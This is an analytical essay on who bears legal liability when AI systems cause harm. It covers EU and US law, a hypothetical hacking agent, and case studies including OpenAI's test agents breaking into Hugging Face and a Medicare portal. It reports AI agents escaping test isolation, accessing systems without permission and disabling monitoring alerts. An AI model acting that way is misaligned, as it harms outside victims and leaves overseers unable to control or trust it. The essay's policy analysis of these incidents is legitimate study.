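Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or loss of data. Property used only for work is excluded, as are any data used for work. Someone who suffers only financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy has no claim under the directive.

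### Open-source models

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research would normally be exempt. If a company builds that model into a commercial product, the company, not the university, is liable for defects in the model.

It is less clear whether the exemption covers a business that publishes its model's weights. The exemption doesn't apply to software exchanged for a price or, in most cases, for personal data, and supplying something free of charge can still be a commercial activity. Giving a model away to attract customers to a paid version, for example, looks commercial. The model may also fall outside the definition of open source if its licence forbids certain uses, because users must be able to use, modify and redistribute the software freely.

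A commercial release raises another difficulty, because a manufacturer's "control" includes modifications by others that it "authorises or consents to", and an open licence expressly permits people to modify the model. A court might conclude that every licensed modification remains within the developer's control, so the developer couldn't blame a defect on a later change. The preamble offers developers some protection, since merely making it technically possible to connect or integrate another component doesn't count as consent, but a licence to modify goes further. Treating an open licence as continuing control would be strange when the developer can no longer reach the copies, and courts may well reject it.

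### Progress in the member states

A directive works through national laws, and a victim generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass these laws, and many were late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published on 3 November, lists only Hungary and Croatia as having finished. Another 12 countries had started, while 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress.

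That count doesn't include Germany's law, which the government published on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). German courts will also be able to order disclosure from suppliers and others who aren't parties to the case, which could help a patient who sues the pharmacy when the developer has the test results. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports that a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a law that would start on 1 January 2027, about three weeks after the deadline.

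National laws will differ somewhat, although the directive mostly forbids stricter or looser versions. Eversheds Sutherland report that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which makes it easier for victims to benefit from it. Outside the EU, the Law Commission for England and Wales proposed in October 2026 that software and AI should count as products under British law, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

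### Modifiers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules about modification, which cover a company's duties to regulators rather than compensation. Artificial Impact's *Who's accountable when your AI model is wrong?* explains that under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on it becomes its provider. The company then has to document and test the system. The same applies to a company that puts an ordinary AI system to a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants.

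Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^24. This rule spares small companies from paperwork over minor adjustments, but computation is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. A company could remove the model's safeguards with less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold amount.

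A breach of the AI Act could also help a victim in court, since a product that breaks a mandatory safety rule may be presumed defective. But the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, victims can't base the presumption on those duties.

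### Contracts that move the bill

Companies can use contracts to pass losses to their customers. JPMorgan, for example, leaves losses caused by an AI agent with the customer, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The product directive wouldn't prevent this, because it covers injuries rather than lost money.

No contract can limit what a company owes an injured person for harm that the directive covers. Companies can still agree among themselves which of them will ultimately bear the cost. For example, a larger manufacturer can agree to give up its right to reimbursement from a small software maker if the software turns out to be defective.

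Such agreements protect a developer only as far as the other company can pay. Suppose a start-up promises to cover all the developer's losses, and a court orders both to pay €5 million. If the start-up has only €200,000, the developer must pay the other €4.8 million. A developer that relies on the promise therefore has a reason to check the start-up's finances and how carefully it uses the model.

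### A fine-tuned model that floods a house

In another invented example, a developer publishes the weights of a capable model. A small security firm fine-tunes its copy, which means training it further on the firm's own data, and removes the safeguards against hacking. The firm turns the model into an agent by connecting it to tools that can act on the internet, and tells it to stop attacks on the firm's customers. The agent traces an attack to a stranger's home computer, which criminals have hijacked, and wipes the computer. That computer controlled the heating, so the pipes freeze and the house floods. The owner loses his family photos and must pay $50,000 for repairs.

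If the house is near Lake Tahoe in California, the owner has a good negligence claim against the firm, because the firm removed the safeguards and let the agent attack computers without asking anyone. AB 316 stops the firm from arguing that the agent chose its target autonomously. The firm can still argue that nobody could have foreseen a flood, but damage to the wrong computer was an obvious danger, and many home computers control other equipment.

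His claim against the developer is much weaker. He has to show what a reasonable developer would have done differently, such as testing how easily customers can remove the safeguards or keeping the weights private. The developer can reply that the firm would have used another company's model. It can also blame the firm for removing the safeguards, although the removal was foreseeable and might not break the chain of causation. If he sues under product liability law instead, the developer can argue that it supplied a sound model and took no part in building the agent.

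The owner would have a better chance if he could show that the developer knew the model was unusually good at hacking and its safeguards were easy to remove. Suppose a jury then holds both companies liable, with 80% of the fault on the firm and 20% on the developer. California generally lets him collect all of his financial losses from either company, so if the firm is bankrupt, the developer pays the whole $50,000.

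If the house is in Hungary and the firm first uses the agent there in 2027, the owner doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The firm counts as the agent's manufacturer because it built the agent and put it into service in its business. The firm might argue that the fine-tuning wasn't a substantial modification if the developer had foreseen it, but the agent as a whole is still the firm's product. An agent that wipes a stranger's computer is probably defective, and the law covers both the house and the photos.

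The developer is not liable under the directive if it published the model outside a commercial activity. If the release was commercial, the owner can also sue the developer as the maker of a defective component. The developer will argue that the safeguards worked when it released the model and that the firm's design caused the defect. This defence looks strong unless a court decides that the open licence kept the firm's changes within the developer's control. If the developer released the model before 9 December 2026, the older rules apply to the model, even though the new ones apply to the firm's agent.

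Small changes to the facts can alter the result considerably.

| Change to the example | Negligence in California | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| The firm fine-tunes and uses the model on the developer's own servers | Stronger claim against the developer, which could have noticed the attacks and stopped them | The developer can't rely on the open-source exemption and has more difficulty blaming a later change |
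| The firm leaves the safeguards on, but they fail | Stronger claim against the developer | The firm is still liable, and the developer may be liable for a defective component |
| The flooded building belongs to a company | The company can sue | The company can't claim |
| The owner had ignored security updates | He recovers less if this was careless | A court may reduce his compensation |

The company that turned the model into a hacking agent would probably not become the provider of a general-purpose model under the AI Act, because its fine-tuning used too little computation. It might therefore have none of the duties of such a model's developer, although it would be the easiest company to sue.

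### Tracing the human choices

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, has proposed a common method for cases like this in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes how he divides an AI system's life into five layers of human choice:

- the objective that the system should pursue
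- its training, including the choice of data and feedback
- its deployment, including the permissions and safeguards
- the user's instructions
- care after deployment, such as monitoring and repairs

At each layer of the supply chain, a court would ask who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm and how to divide responsibility. No one would be liable merely for being part of the chain.

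In the flooded house case, the developer chose the original objective and did most of the training. The firm added its own training, chose the tools and gave the instructions. The framework's fifth layer is also relevant, because the developer couldn't monitor the downloaded copy and the firm apparently didn't. An investigator would want to know why nobody could stop the agent before it wiped the computer.

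Hilbert acknowledges four obstacles: companies' contributions are hard to separate, the evidence is often inside opaque systems, systems change over time, and lawsuits are slow. For shared responsibility, he points to the American law on cleaning up hazardous waste, under which one company may have to pay the whole bill if nobody can divide the harm. For hidden evidence, he suggests that once foreseeable harm has occurred, a company should have to show that it had taken adequate care.

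The European product directive lets victims claim the full amount from any liable company and lets courts presume a defect. Italy has gone further with a decree in force since 30 September 2026. According to Mondaq, it gives victims of AI systems a rebuttable presumption of causation and lets them sue liability insurers directly.

Hilbert's layers are a useful guide to what evidence to collect. They are less helpful for deciding how much each company should pay, which he leaves to existing legal rules. Two judges could agree on every choice in the flooded house case and still disagree about whether publishing the weights was reasonable.

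### Proposals in Washington and Brussels

On 30 September 2026, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, prompted partly by the break-in at Hugging Face. Its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that AI developers should face the same product liability standards as other manufacturers. Chris Painter, the president of METR, asked for more public information about models' capabilities and incidents. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

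Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that by the following day, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would extend parts of the federal anti-hacking law to those who build and operate agents. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place for an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack.

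The bill is more lenient than Hawley's comparison with faulty products suggests, because a developer with reasonable safeguards wouldn't be liable, but it is also harsher, because executives could go to prison. In the flooded house case, the security firm would be an obvious target. The developer's liability would depend on whether a safeguard counts as reasonable when any customer who downloads the model can remove it. If it doesn't, developers might have to stop publishing the weights of models that can hack.

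The bill looks unlikely to pass. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley is at odds with much of his party and the White House, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected more regulation of AI.

European politicians are also divided. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

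Kokalari's reply doesn't address compensation, because the AI Act regulates companies but doesn't give victims a general right to damages. Her opponents' main comparison is also weaker than it sounds. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, said nobody would excuse the maker of an exploding phone charger, but the new product directive already applies if a commercial AI product injures someone in the same way.

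Her proposal to cover the testing and development of AI would add more. Under the product directive, a developer isn't liable if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. This could exclude harm from a model that escapes during pre-release testing. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have intensified the debate over who should answer for such harm. If the victim is a company, the directive wouldn't apply even after release, so the company would have to rely on national law.

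## Cases arranged by who controlled the system

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that a model can harm another company before the model is released. OpenAI's agents attacked the platform during a test that OpenAI had set up. In other recent cases, an outside evaluator ran the test or a member of the public was talking to a chatbot, so the developer could blame someone else.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

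OpenAI chose the models, built the test environment and decided how closely to watch it. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing services. OpenAI said the incident didn't affect customer data, which fits Hugging Face's account only if OpenAI meant its own customers.

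OpenAI's safety framework mostly concerns what the company does before it releases a dangerous model. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran internal tests in secure environments with constant oversight. The complaint adds that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes its public products' safeguards during these tests. That can be reasonable, and AISI does the same to find out what a model can do, but it leaves only isolation and monitoring to protect outsiders. The state alleges that both were inadequate, that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs in the preceding weeks, and that it broke its own internal policies.

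OpenAI admitted part of this in a report of 26 August, acknowledging that its models had bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet. It called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and faster intervention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes this as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. The state makes two claims, and the remedies it seeks don't include damages for Hugging Face.

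The first claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, relies heavily on the difference between what OpenAI said about its safety and what it did. If the court accepts that argument, it will hold OpenAI to criteria that OpenAI itself announced.

The second claim is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with the rights of a whole community. The state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of testing this way, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Weil complained that courts ask whether a company took the usual precautions but not whether the activity was worth the risk. The nuisance claim would make a court consider something close to that second question.

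The total penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 together. OpenAI says it spends more than that a day reviewing old records for similar incidents. If the court instead counted one violation for each customer OpenAI had misled, and there were a million of them, the maximum would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it tests models.

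OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to the complaint. International Business Times UK points out that these aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but the public can't tell how many because, the state says, OpenAI refused to provide details of all of them.

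OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This reply may help OpenAI argue that it took reasonable care, since courts look at what other companies do, but it is a poor answer to the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also examining Anthropic in September.

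The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. METR had warned in June that later models might learn to evade the monitoring that had caught GPT-5.6 Sol.

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, had already sued OpenAI in late September. It wants a court order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the break-in serious but the lawsuit "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. The nonprofit has to show that it was harmed itself, and it claims the effort it spent educating regulators and the public about the attack as that harm, which looks indirect. Hugging Face would not have this difficulty, but it filed neither lawsuit.

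No court has ruled on either case. Attorneys general in other states are also demanding information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but the California complaint describes agents that should have stayed inside a research environment. This difference affects whether a rule that begins only at release would apply.

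### The Medicare portal in Australia

The agent that got into an Australian Medicare portal was researching medical spending, a much more ordinary task than the cybersecurity test the agents at Hugging Face were taking. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 19 June 2026, Australian time, it retrieved public and non-public data from a service that publishes Medicare statistics.

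OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords. The California complaint refers to attacks on "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information". If that phrase includes the Medicare portal, it could accurately describe the database's contents and still give the wrong impression of what the agent saw.

The delay in telling Australia caused at least as much anger as the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened. It waited another four weeks before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. The government was also slow. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office learned of the breach.

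Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, but had learned to inform people even with partial information. This is the right lesson for a security flaw, because anyone else who found the flaw could have used it while OpenAI was investigating.

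Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Disclosing the breach made OpenAI's record look worse, just as Anthropic's report on Chinese hackers did for Anthropic. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and is reviewing its tests back to November 2025. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites, though how reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly it looked.

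Existing reporting rules would have helped little, because a breach like this would probably not count as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. It is also reviewing whether the breach broke existing law.

At the hearing, Kwon suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites, since criminals could use AI agents deliberately. California argues the opposite in its complaint, that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Kwon's advice is sensible, because the portal had a flaw that others could have found too. But it doesn't reduce OpenAI's responsibility for its own agent. OpenAI could have prevented this breach by controlling one system, whereas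 relying on website security would require every website owner in the world to improve theirs.

### Tests that involve an outside partner

Control is harder to assign when one organisation supplies the model and another runs the test. In AISI's cyber test of July 2026, for example, OpenAI supplied the agents that targeted real people and organisations, while AISI wrote the instructions, which did not rule this out.

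Both organisations could have prevented this. AISI could have restricted the agents' internet access, and OpenAI knew from its own work how its models behave when a task is difficult. Neither had a complete view, and each could reasonably have assumed that the other was watching, so bringing in an outside evaluator creates a new way to miss precautions. The two organisations could make a short agreement before the test on who monitors the agents, who can stop them and who must tell the victims.

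On 30 July Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. Its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A misconfiguration is a human mistake, so an investigator would start with whoever set up the evaluations and whoever was supposed to check them. If these were different organisations, the one that made the mistake might not be the only one at fault, because Anthropic would still have chosen to supply models capable of breaking into real networks.

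### Character.AI and the families who sued

Chatbot cases differ from these tests because the person harmed is often the user. Character.AI ran the app that 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III used before he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. She alleged that Character.AI did not tell her or offer help when her son expressed suicidal thoughts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026).

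Character.AI controlled the chatbot and could read, filter or stop its conversations. Google's control is more debatable. Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI, and Google licensed the startup's technology and rehired them in August 2024, after the boy's death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims against both companies go ahead. She allowed Garcia to argue that the app was a defective product and that Google was liable as a component supplier because it had allegedly played a substantial part in integrating its models into the app.

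In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle the case and others brought by families in Colorado, Texas and New York, so no court decided whether the app was defective or how much responsibility Google had. Google's share is especially hard to infer from a joint settlement, since a company may pay to avoid a trial it expects to win.

The usual AI safety criteria had little to do with this case. Character.AI wasn't among the companies that promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit, and those frameworks focus on much larger disasters. The company introduced new limits for minors after families sued. The lawsuits also prompted new legislation in California, including SB 243, which took effect in January 2026 and requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The harm therefore led to criteria that now apply to other companies.

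Families with unsettled claims may have trouble collecting any money. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) confirms. It estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. The company faced lawsuits and investigations, but it was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month, largely because computing power and AI specialists are expensive. Its bankruptcy therefore doesn't show that liability for chatbots drives companies out of business.

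Character.AI has filed for bankruptcy and hopes to use the process to resolve all the claims against it together. Filing normally pauses private lawsuits, although states can usually continue to enforce laws that protect the public. Kentucky alleges that the company's chatbots led children into self-harm. Pennsylvania sued after a Character.AI chatbot allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

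The company has proposed selling the app and the business to a new firm called Smirks and Pangs for $24.7 million in cash, and licensing the technology to Disney for $20 million, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Suppose $30 million is left after bankruptcy costs and debts that take priority, and the remaining creditors are owed $60 million. A family with a $2 million claim would then receive $1 million. The families whose January settlements included Google were probably in a much better position, because Google can pay.

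This is a real example of the judgment-proof problem. Simple economic models of the problem treat a company's assets as fixed, but much of an AI company's value lies in its staff, who can leave. Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* reports that Disney hired 66 of Character.AI's 86 employees and is expected to pay them $180 million over three years, nine times the price of its licence. The money Disney pays the employees doesn't go to Character.AI's creditors. The article also reports that 41 states thought the hiring had put other bidders at a disadvantage.

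A judge allowed the sale process to continue but didn't approve the releases from liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated. The court may consider these later. The states also opposed the sale of users' data, including children's conversations, and Smirks and Pangs has agreed not to take the accounts or data of anyone under 18. Somebody will still have to preserve the relevant conversations, because they may be a family's best evidence.

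The sales still needed a judge's approval in early December. The state attorneys general asked to delay the 7 December hearing by a week, according to *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026).

### Deaths that families blame on ChatGPT

OpenAI also runs its own chatbot, but it has far more money than Character.AI and is fighting the claims against it. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had guided him towards his death. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

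The reply depends on treating the boy's conduct as misuse. But teenagers in distress are foreseeable users, and OpenAI already tested its models' answers about self-harm. In the month the parents sued, it acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A test made up of short exchanges could miss this weakness. OpenAI therefore had a criterion for the right harm but may not have tested the conditions in which that harm was most likely. The parents still have to show that better safeguards would probably have saved their son.

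A regulator's impression of a company can change quickly. In September 2025 Bonta said he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response to the lawsuit and to other reports of harm to children, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Fourteen months later he sued OpenAI over Hugging Face, and he now accuses the company of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. He hasn't necessarily contradicted himself, since the subjects are different.

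Other states have gone to court over ChatGPT itself. Florida sued in June 2026, alleging that OpenAI had hidden serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Florida also seeks to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable, which could affect his decisions even where the company expects to absorb any damages. In October, a bipartisan group of eight states filed lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others.

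OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. The states' allegations are much broader than a single family's, and include dangerous medical advice and encouragement of paranoia. Their breadth makes it easier to show a pattern, but harder to identify which product change would have prevented each injury.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In the Tumbler Ridge shooting of February 2026, a ChatGPT user killed other people. OpenAI controlled the chatbot and its monitoring, but not the weapon. The dispute is largely about what OpenAI should have done with information it already had.

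OpenAI has said that it banned the account in June 2025 and considered contacting the police, but decided that the activity didn't meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. If this is true, OpenAI applied a criterion fixed in advance, the activity didn't meet it, and people still died. But only OpenAI had agreed to that criterion, and an investigator could ask whether the risk should have to be imminent. A user may plan an attack for months, and the company will rarely know the date.

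With a lower threshold, the police would also receive more reports about people who were writing fiction or venting anger, and some users who needed help might stop talking about violent thoughts.

OpenAI faces more than 30 lawsuits over the shooting, according to Hindustan Times. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued, alleging that the company failed to report the killer's activity. OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy and said it had strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards.

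### How far responsibility followed control

The companies that controlled the systems were the ones that faced lawsuits or had to explain themselves to parliament, but control was not the only factor in whether they accepted responsibility.

| Case | Who controlled the system | Did earlier criteria cover the harm? | The company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Yes, through promises of isolation and monitoring | Admitted that its controls failed, disputes the lawsuits |
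| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Partly; no clear deadline for telling the victim | Apologised |
| AISI's cyber test | AISI ran the test, OpenAI supplied the model | Partly; the instructions didn't rule out the wider internet | Each side had expected the test to run differently |
| Garcia | Character.AI; Google's role was in dispute | Hardly at all | Settled |
| Raine | OpenAI, with the boy choosing what to ask | Partly; long conversations were a weak point | Disputes liability |
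| Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI ran the chatbot, the killer carried out the attack | Yes, but OpenAI judged that the account fell below the threshold | Strengthened safeguards |

OpenAI was most willing to admit fault where its own agents had acted and it had no user to blame. It may also have been more willing to apologise in Australia because no one there had yet claimed damages. An apology to a bereaved family could become evidence in a trial, so a company's lawyers will usually advise against one. Someone who judged developers by their apologies would therefore be judging them partly by their legal risk.

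None of these cases has yet produced a final ruling on who was liable. The Garcia case settled without a verdict, and the lawsuits against OpenAI are unresolved. So far the developers have answered for harm mainly through settlements, public explanations and promises to change. These can be useful, but they don't establish how much care the law requires of future developers.

### How often the criteria covered the harm

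Most of these cases had criteria of some kind, but the criteria usually didn't cover the situation in which the harm occurred. OpenAI had strong safeguards for public models but removed them for internal ones. It also tested answers about self-harm, but its safeguards were weaker in long conversations. The developer would have to apply its existing criteria to more of the situations where people can get hurt, because adding more dangers to a safety framework wouldn't fix either problem.

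The Hugging Face and Tumbler Ridge cases call for different remedies. If California is right that OpenAI broke its own policies in the Hugging Face case, those policies may have been adequate but needed enforcing. If OpenAI correctly applied its threshold for contacting the police in the Tumbler Ridge case, better enforcement would have changed nothing, and the threshold itself needs examining. A judge who looked only at the harm would treat both cases as failures but would not learn which remedy to demand in each.

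Six cases can't show how often criteria fail. They became known because something went wrong, whereas a test that stops a dangerous release seldom leads to a lawsuit or a parliamentary hearing. To estimate the failure rate, somebody would also need to examine the releases that developers delayed or changed because of a test. OpenAI's 80 incidents would be a good starting point for studying the failures, since they include events that never reached a court. For each incident, an independent investigator could check whether OpenAI had a relevant rule, whether its staff followed it, and whether anyone outside the company suffered harm.

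## Whether meeting the criteria should protect a developer from liability

When a model harms people even though its developer met every agreed criterion, courts or legislators have to decide whether the developer is still liable. Protecting the developer gives it a reason to accept outside checks, but leaves victims to bear the losses from any problems the checks missed.

### Five possible rules

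In the pharmacy example, a model could give 3 dangerous answers to 1,000 test questions, pass the agreed test, and still give a customer an answer that puts her in hospital. The table shows how passing could affect her claim against the developer.

| Effect of meeting the criteria | What happens to the customer's claim | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | She has to prove only that the chatbot caused her injury | Strict liability for dynamite blasting |
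| Evidence of care | The developer can show the jury its test result, and she can argue that a careful developer would have done more | The usual American rule in negligence cases |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court sides with the developer unless she produces good enough evidence against it | Texas law on products that meet mandatory federal safety standards |
| Defence | She loses if the developer proves that it passed | Michigan's former law on federally approved drugs |
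| Immunity | The court dismisses her claim | Federal law on the most closely reviewed medical devices |

A defence and an immunity can both protect a developer from liability, but a developer that relies on a defence has to prove that it met the conditions, which may take a trial. A court can usually dismiss a claim barred by an immunity early in the case.

Exceptions to a liability protection can matter as much as the protection itself. In Texas, a manufacturer that met the federal safety standard is presumed not liable, but an injured person can overcome that presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld information from the government. Michigan's law protecting makers of approved drugs had exceptions for fraud and bribery, but injured patients could rarely use them, and the state repealed the law in 2023.

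### What American courts do now

American courts normally treat compliance with safety regulations as evidence of reasonable care. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law, a company that obeyed a safety regulation can still be negligent if a reasonable company would have taken additional precautions. For example, a driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog is careless if a sensible person would have slowed down.

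Following industry practice doesn't guarantee protection from liability either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. An AI developer could be held liable for the same reason if it skipped a cheap and useful test that its competitors also skip.

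This approach makes sense when the criteria are incomplete. For instance, a court can consider whether OpenAI tested ChatGPT's answers about self-harm thoroughly enough in long conversations. But a developer can't be sure in advance how much a court will demand.

### The medical device exception

Congress gave the makers of some medical devices much stronger protection. In 1996 a doctor inserted a Medtronic balloon catheter into Charles Riegel's artery and inflated it beyond the pressure stated on its label. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued, arguing that the design and label were defective.

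In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court voted eight to one to reject the main claims of a couple who had sued the maker of a catheter. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the catheter, and a 1976 federal law forbids states to add their own safety requirements for such devices. The court reasoned that a jury's verdict against the design would amount to an additional requirement. Justice Ginsburg dissented because she thought Congress had passed the law to protect patients and hadn't meant to take away their right to sue.

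Medtronic had to do far more than publish a report to get this protection. The FDA spent an average of about 1,200 hours reviewing each application of this kind and could refuse approval. After approval, the manufacturer needed the agency's permission for any design change that affected safety. Most devices reach the market through a quicker review based on their similarity to an existing product, and their makers generally don't get the same protection. Even when a manufacturer is protected, patients can still sue if it broke the federal rules and state law gives them a matching claim.

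No American regulator reviews AI models this thoroughly before release. Even if one did, developers would find it hard to freeze an approved design, because some update their models almost weekly.

### Ball's private regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes certifying companies instead of individual models, partly because models change quickly. A government commission would license several private bodies, each of which would write its own safety standards. A developer could choose one, meet its standards and accept a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort (for wrongful injury) over harm caused by customers who misuse its models.

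Ball mainly argues that AI is becoming a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. Victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company. An electricity company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not if a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. Ball thinks statutes and regulation deal with this kind of misuse better than lawsuits do.

Ball also doubts that foreseeability can limit a developer's liability, since intelligence is involved in everything people do. He imagines that humans are still basically apes until someone finds a spring whose water makes them intelligent and starts selling it. He thinks it would be absurd to hold the seller liable for everything people then do with their intelligence.

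Ball's other reasons are more practical. Victims tend to sue whoever has the most money, even if someone else is more to blame. He gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic and then sold. An injured person would find Anthropic the easiest company to sue, however small its part in the harm. Ball also worries that judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first standards for AI, and that a single bad ruling could set American developers back months in their competition with China.

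Certification would also give developers a reason to show their records to an outsider, which the threat of lawsuits does not.

### What Ball leaves open to lawsuits

Ball's protection doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Gross negligence is much more serious carelessness than ordinary negligence. The protection also doesn't cover claims under other laws, such as those on civil rights or consumer protection.

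The protection also doesn't cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. Ball says a developer should probably face liability if its model escapes from a test environment and defrauds strangers. OpenAI would therefore have had no protection for the break-in at Hugging Face, even if it had been certified. It might have been protected if a customer had used a public model to carry out the same attack.

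Private bodies that certify developers might compete for customers by being lenient. Ball responds that the government could revoke the licence of a negligent body, and every developer that body had certified would then lose its protection from liability. A careful company would have a reason to avoid a lax body, because another client's disaster could expose the company to lawsuits.

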